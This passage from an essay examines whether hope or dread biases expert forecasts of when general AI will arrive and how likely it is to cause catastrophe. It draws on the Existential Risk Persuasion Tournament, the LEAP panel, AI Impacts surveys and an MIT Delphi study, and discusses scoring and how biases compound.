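The high averages may also have causes unrelated to wishes or fears. A panelist who has no idea how severe a harm would be might divide the 100% evenly among the five levels, giving catastrophe 20%. A minority of high answers can also raise the average considerably. If 80 of 100 experts answer 2% and the other 20 answer 45%, the average is 10.6%, although the median is 2%.

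A severity effect would matter when organisations use such results to rank risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full paper on the study, cites a risk management standard that recommends ranking risks by their impact multiplied by their likelihood. Suppose two risks each have a 5% probability, but one would cause $10 billion in damage and the other $100 billion. The second should get ten times as much weight. If its severity leads experts to put its probability at 10%, it will get twenty times as much, because the calculation counts its severity twice.

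The difference between the two sets of estimates may be more reliable than either set alone. If fear adds four percentage points to an expert's estimates both with and without additional measures, the reduction the expert expects from the measures is unchanged. But experts who want governments to act may overestimate how much the measures would help. Organisers could check for this by asking panelists which measures they support and comparing the reductions supporters and opponents expect.

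## Forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophe

Most published forecasts of when general AI will arrive, or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, come from single-round surveys and forecasting tournaments rather than Delphi studies. General AI (AGI) roughly means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary by survey. Researchers have seldom compared these forecasts with what the forecasters want, so there is little direct evidence of desirability bias in them. One test found no clear sign that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. In several recent cases, experts expected too little progress in AI, though hope for progress should have made them expect too much.

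### A tournament, a Delphi study and a standing panel

Like a Delphi study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had several rounds and an exchange of arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants had months to argue with one another, whereas Delphi panelists usually read only a summary of each other's reasons.

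The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward participants for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. This method rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. It discourages people from exaggerating on their own, but it can't correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose a group that didn't care about the outcome would give extinction a 4% chance, but dread leads everyone to answer 2%. A participant who wants a high score should predict 2%.

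By contrast, MIT's study of AI risks, described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was a true Delphi with three rounds in late 2025. The experts' highest estimate was a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill in deception or cyberattacks, would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took additional measures. This is not comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction, because $100 billion of damage could count as a catastrophe. The experts did not forecast when general AI would arrive, and there seems to be no recent Delphi study in which a large panel did.

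The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and panelists wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. LEAP is not a Delphi, because panelists mostly answer new questions in each wave instead of revising their earlier answers.

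### Hope and dread do not each have one direction

Hope for general AI could make it seem both nearer and safer. The effect of dread is less predictable, because it could lead people to deny a danger or to exaggerate it. The table shows the most likely shifts from what the same person would forecast if they were indifferent.

| Feeling about general AI | Expected arrival | Probability of catastrophe |
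|---|---|---|
| Hope | Earlier | Lower |
| Dread that leads to denial | Later | Lower |
| Dread that leads to a severity effect | Earlier | Higher |

A researcher who hopes general AI will cure diseases may expect it in 2035 instead of 2045, and may struggle to imagine it killing people. A researcher who dreads general AI may find the thought of it so unpleasant that he decides it is a century away, much as participants in the shock experiment became worse at recognising the threatening pattern. Another frightened researcher may think being caught unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon, and therefore give an earlier date and a higher risk.

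Readers cannot tell from a forecast alone which of these feelings, if any, produced it. A forecaster who gives a late date and a low risk could be in denial, or could have calmly judged that present methods will not lead to general AI. An early date with a high risk could come from a severity effect or from close attention to recent results.

Many people are both hopeful and worried about AI. Hope could lower their estimates of the risk of catastrophe while fear raises them, so knowing a panelist's attitude does not settle the direction of the bias either. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the publication Cybernews of 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. About 49% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long term, and 64% considered it at least somewhat plausible that a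 self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so at least a dozen gave both answers.

An employer's interests are also a poor guide to its staff's forecasts. Staff at an AI company have a financial reason to play down the risks. Yet Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article from September 2026 reports that the head of a safety research team at Anthropic publicly gave a chance of more than 10% that AI would kill everyone within a decade. The estimate may have been sincere, but it could also reflect strategic forecasting, since a safety team has more influence if people think the danger is great. A company that wants investors may prefer an early date for general AI, while one that wants to avoid regulation may prefer a late one.

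### Do people expect AI just in time to save them?

People who hope that AI will save them from death may expect it to arrive shortly before they would otherwise die, a hypothesis that researchers can test. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, called this tendency the Maes-Garreau law. It is based on an informal observation by Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected public predictions of when people would be able to transfer their minds to computers. The dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. However, nobody kept the data, according to *The Maes-Garreau Law* by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI.

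Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the idea with a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of these. Only twelve, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

If the predicted dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen within those five years by chance. The observed share is only slightly higher. AI Impacts ran a different check on a later version of the database and found a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and the number of years they expected to wait for AI. The correlation would be strongly negative if everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, because a sixty-year-old would then expect to wait about thirty years less than a thirty-year-old.

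This is good evidence that the wish to escape death is not the main influence on the predicted dates. It provides little evidence about other reasons for wanting AI, such as curiosity, money or the hope of curing other people's diseases, because these need not grow stronger with age. AI Impacts also points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from dying. The pattern could still exist in predictions about technologies that would directly save people, including the mind transfers that Maes looked at.

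### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictors favoured dates 15 to 25 years ahead. A common explanation, they note, is that such a date makes a researcher's work look relevant but can't be proved wrong during their career. That would be strategic forecasting rather than hope. The Japanese forecasts for stopping the spread of cancer stayed about the same distance in the future. Strategy is only one possible reason for either pattern.

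Their best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions look like those of non-experts, turned out to be based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong then compared predictors by occupation, with these results:

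| Predictors | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers trying to build general AI were far more likely than other AI researchers to expect it fairly soon. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports a median difference of around two decades. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and about sixty years or more between the least optimistic.

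Hope may explain why AGI researchers expect general AI so soon, since people who devote their careers to it presumably want it more than most of their colleagues do. But AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* lists three other possible explanations. These researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, they may have seen progress that others have not heard about, or they may have joined the field because they already expected success. Comparing groups can't show which explanation is right, either for them or for the specialists in the German and Austrian technology Delphis.

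### Do hopeful or worried people give different forecasts?

AI Impacts suggests that a better test than age is whether people who believe AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. LEAP's results from spring 2026 allow a crude version of this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how three groups expected AI to affect the United States over the next 20 years, and when they expected an AI model to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours.

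| Group | Expect a positive effect | Median year for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% | 2028 |
| Experts | 58% | 2030 |
| Public | 42% | 2037 |

The more hopeful groups gave earlier dates, which is consistent with desirability bias. But with only three groups, the rankings in the two columns would match by chance one time in six. The groups also differ in knowledge and forecasting skill, and the effect a group expects is itself a forecast rather than a wish. Brauner and colleagues' survey found a similar relationship among individual AI experts, but it could not separate hope from knowledge either.

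The organisers of the large surveys could do much better by adding one question. They could ask respondents how much they would welcome general AI by 2040, on a scale with a labelled neutral point, and relate the answers to the forecasts. With 1,500 respondents, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.07. LEAP has only a few hundred members who return for later waves, so its organisers could detect only correlations of about 0.17 or more. But they could check whether a returning panelist's desirability rating in one wave predicts how their forecast dates change by the next. Knowledge that panelists already had in the earlier wave would be less likely to explain those changes.

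Karger and colleagues come closer to testing the influence of concern. In the tournament, strong proponents of the view that AI is a serious risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. Karger and colleagues think this fits participants who look for evidence that supports their view when the danger of embarrassment is remote. Krizan and Windschitl similarly argued that wishes influence forecasts less when the forecasts will soon be proved right or wrong.

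Part of this pattern could arise without bias. Someone who expects general AI around 2050 and considers it very dangerous should give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to explain this way and look more like the false consensus effect. But people who are convinced of a danger don't want it to happen, so if they search selectively for evidence, they may be defending a belief or a cause, which is different from desirability bias as this literature defines it.

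A smaller follow-up could have separated the two. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it discussed why they disagreed. Both groups would presumably rate an AI catastrophe as extremely undesirable, so asking how desirable the catastrophe would be would not distinguish them. It might help to ask what they would lose if their side were wrong, such as funding, reputation or a favoured policy.

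### The latest estimates and their conditions

Two large surveys reported in 2026 gave different median dates for general AI, 2042 and 2050. Much of the difference may come from what the organisers asked.

The later date comes from LEAP, whose organisers define general AI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

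The median forecast of a 50% chance of general AI by 2050 assumes that it arrives before 2100, a condition newspaper readers could easily miss. Someone who gave exactly the median answers, including an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional probability was 62.5%, which is around 2057 or 2058 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

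Panelists were also predicting what their colleagues would say, which can differ from their own forecasts of the technology. Someone who expects general AI in 2040 should give a later date if they think other panelists will be slow to admit it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its introduction to LEAP after readers found an error in how it had presented a question with this kind of wording.

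AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, though researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of them were eligible. They estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

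Other respondents' wishes would have to be extremely strong to affect forecasts as much as the question's wording did. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so evidence about the technology can't easily explain the gap. Dread might explain some of it, since "every occupation" draws attention to lost jobs. But respondents may also have considered different obstacles for each question, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts regards the reasons as unclear.

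AI Impacts asked respondents for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. On average across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. In the 2023 round, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, so people can be hopeful on balance and still see a substantial chance of disaster. The survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

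Newer forecasts tend to predict earlier dates. In the Cybernews survey, 22% of the researchers thought that general AI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. But that survey was small and set a lower bar, defining general AI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had become slightly shorter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI very rapidly. The AI Futures Project also writes about how governments should regulate AI, so if worry has influenced its dates, it has probably not done so through denial.

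### Experts have often expected AI progress too late

National Delphi surveys are known for dates that were too early, but many recent forecasts of AI progress have been too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the 172 questions that can already be scored. Three were about language models' scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). Another was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

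| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

LEAP's panelists may have made a similar mistake. In the spring of 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that a new model had reached 3.1 hours at that success rate.

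Between 2016 and 2024, the predicted date in AI Impacts' surveys for machines that outperform people at every task also moved earlier, from 2061 to 2042. By contrast, the dates in Japan's cancer forecasts moved later by almost a year for each year that passed. Earlier dates are not necessarily more accurate, and nobody can score the AI forecasts until general AI arrives.

These errors make it unlikely that hope dominated the forecasts, but hope may still have had some influence. If an indifferent expert would have given the MATH result a 12% chance and hope raised the answer to 21%, the forecast would still have been too low, but hope would have made it more accurate. Denial could also have caused the errors. However, the experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were and still gave all four outcomes higher probabilities, which is evidence against denial as the main cause.

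A simpler explanation is that most people did not expect language models to improve so quickly. All four results depended on similar advances, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Test scores are also less likely than general AI or human extinction to arouse hope or dread, so forecasts of them reveal more about people's knowledge of the field than about their wishes.

Participants in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, respectively.

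A general enthusiasm for technology can't explain why superforecasters were too hopeful about hydrogen and too cautious about AI. They might have wanted cheap hydrogen more than advanced AI, but nobody asked them about their preferences. They might also have assumed that both fields would advance at a similar, moderate pace, which would lead them to overestimate progress in hydrogen and underestimate it in AI regardless of what they wanted.

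Simple algorithms offer a rough check for desirability bias. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did no better overall than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Panelists' preferences don't affect a trend line, so organisers could use it as a reference and test whether panelists depart from it further for the developments they want. Some departures would reflect real knowledge, but it would be hard to explain a consistent lean towards the wanted outcome in many unrelated fields by knowledge alone.

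### Small shifts add up to a large one

Biases multiply in estimates of catastrophe just as they do in estimates of AI's benefits. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 60% chance of general AI by 2060. If it arrives, she gives a 30% chance that people will lose control of it, and if they do, a 40% chance that this will lead to a catastrophe. Her estimate for this route to catastrophe is

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 7.2%.

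The table shows what happens if feelings move each answer by ten percentage points.

| Case | General AI arrives | People lose control | Catastrophe follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 60% | 30% | 40% | 7.2% |
| All answers lower | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3.0% |
| All answers higher | 70% | 40% | 50% | 14.0% |
| Hope: sooner but safer | 70% | 20% | 30% | 4.2% |
| Dread: later but worse | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10.0% |

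The highest result is almost five times the lowest, although no single answer differs by more than 20 percentage points. A change of the same number of points affects the result most at the least likely steps. Raising a step from 30% to 40% increases the result by a third, while raising one from 60% to 70% increases it by a sixth.

Opposite errors can also offset each other. If hope raised the estimated chance of general AI to 70% and lowered that of losing control to 26%, the result would be 7.3%, almost the same as the unbiased estimate. But a ministry that used the separate answers would prepare for general AI too soon and do too little to prepare for losing control of it.

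Asking about each step separately would reveal such differences between panelists, but organisers could probably adjust only the answer about arrival. Experts disagree about whether they want general AI, so their desirability ratings should vary enough to estimate a slope. The other two steps, like the harms in MIT's study, would have no neutral panelists. The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI to develop a weapon, so panelists who treat its probability as the total risk will understate that risk.

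### Why catastrophe forecasts are hard to check

A warning can prevent the event it describes. Suppose a panel correctly estimates a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040. Governments respond with strict controls that reduce the chance to 2%, and nothing happens. Critics may then accuse the panel of exaggerating out of fear, and the outcome alone can't show whether they are right. Forecasts that assume a particular policy, such as MIT's estimates with and without additional measures, avoid some of this confusion, but only one of the two situations can occur.

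Even if nobody reacted to the forecasts, a single outcome would be very weak evidence of whose forecast was better. One forecaster might give a catastrophe a 1% chance and another 10%. If it doesn't happen, the first will have given that outcome only 1.1 times the probability the second did (99% compared with 90%).

Extinction would also leave nobody to score the forecast. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of *p* receives a penalty of *p*² if humanity survives. An honest forecast of 10% therefore receives a penalty of 0.01 whenever it can be scored, while a forecast of 0% receives a perfect score of zero. A forecaster who cares about the score should always answer 0%, whatever he believes.

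Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust either. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions scored so far and their estimates of long-term risks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

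Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, but also about a smaller AI-related harm and financial losses from cybercrime. The MIT study's estimates are even easier to check because they run only to late 2030. Its experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe if nobody takes additional measures, which implies an expected total of at least 1.8 catastrophes. With practical measures, five risks stayed above 10% and the other nineteen above 5%, which implies at least 1.45.

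One event could count under several risks, and assessors would have to agree on whether AI had caused it. If they found no catastrophe by the end of 2030, that would be some evidence that the panel's estimates were too high, but it would not show whether the experts had been afraid, had misunderstood the scale or had been wrong about AI.
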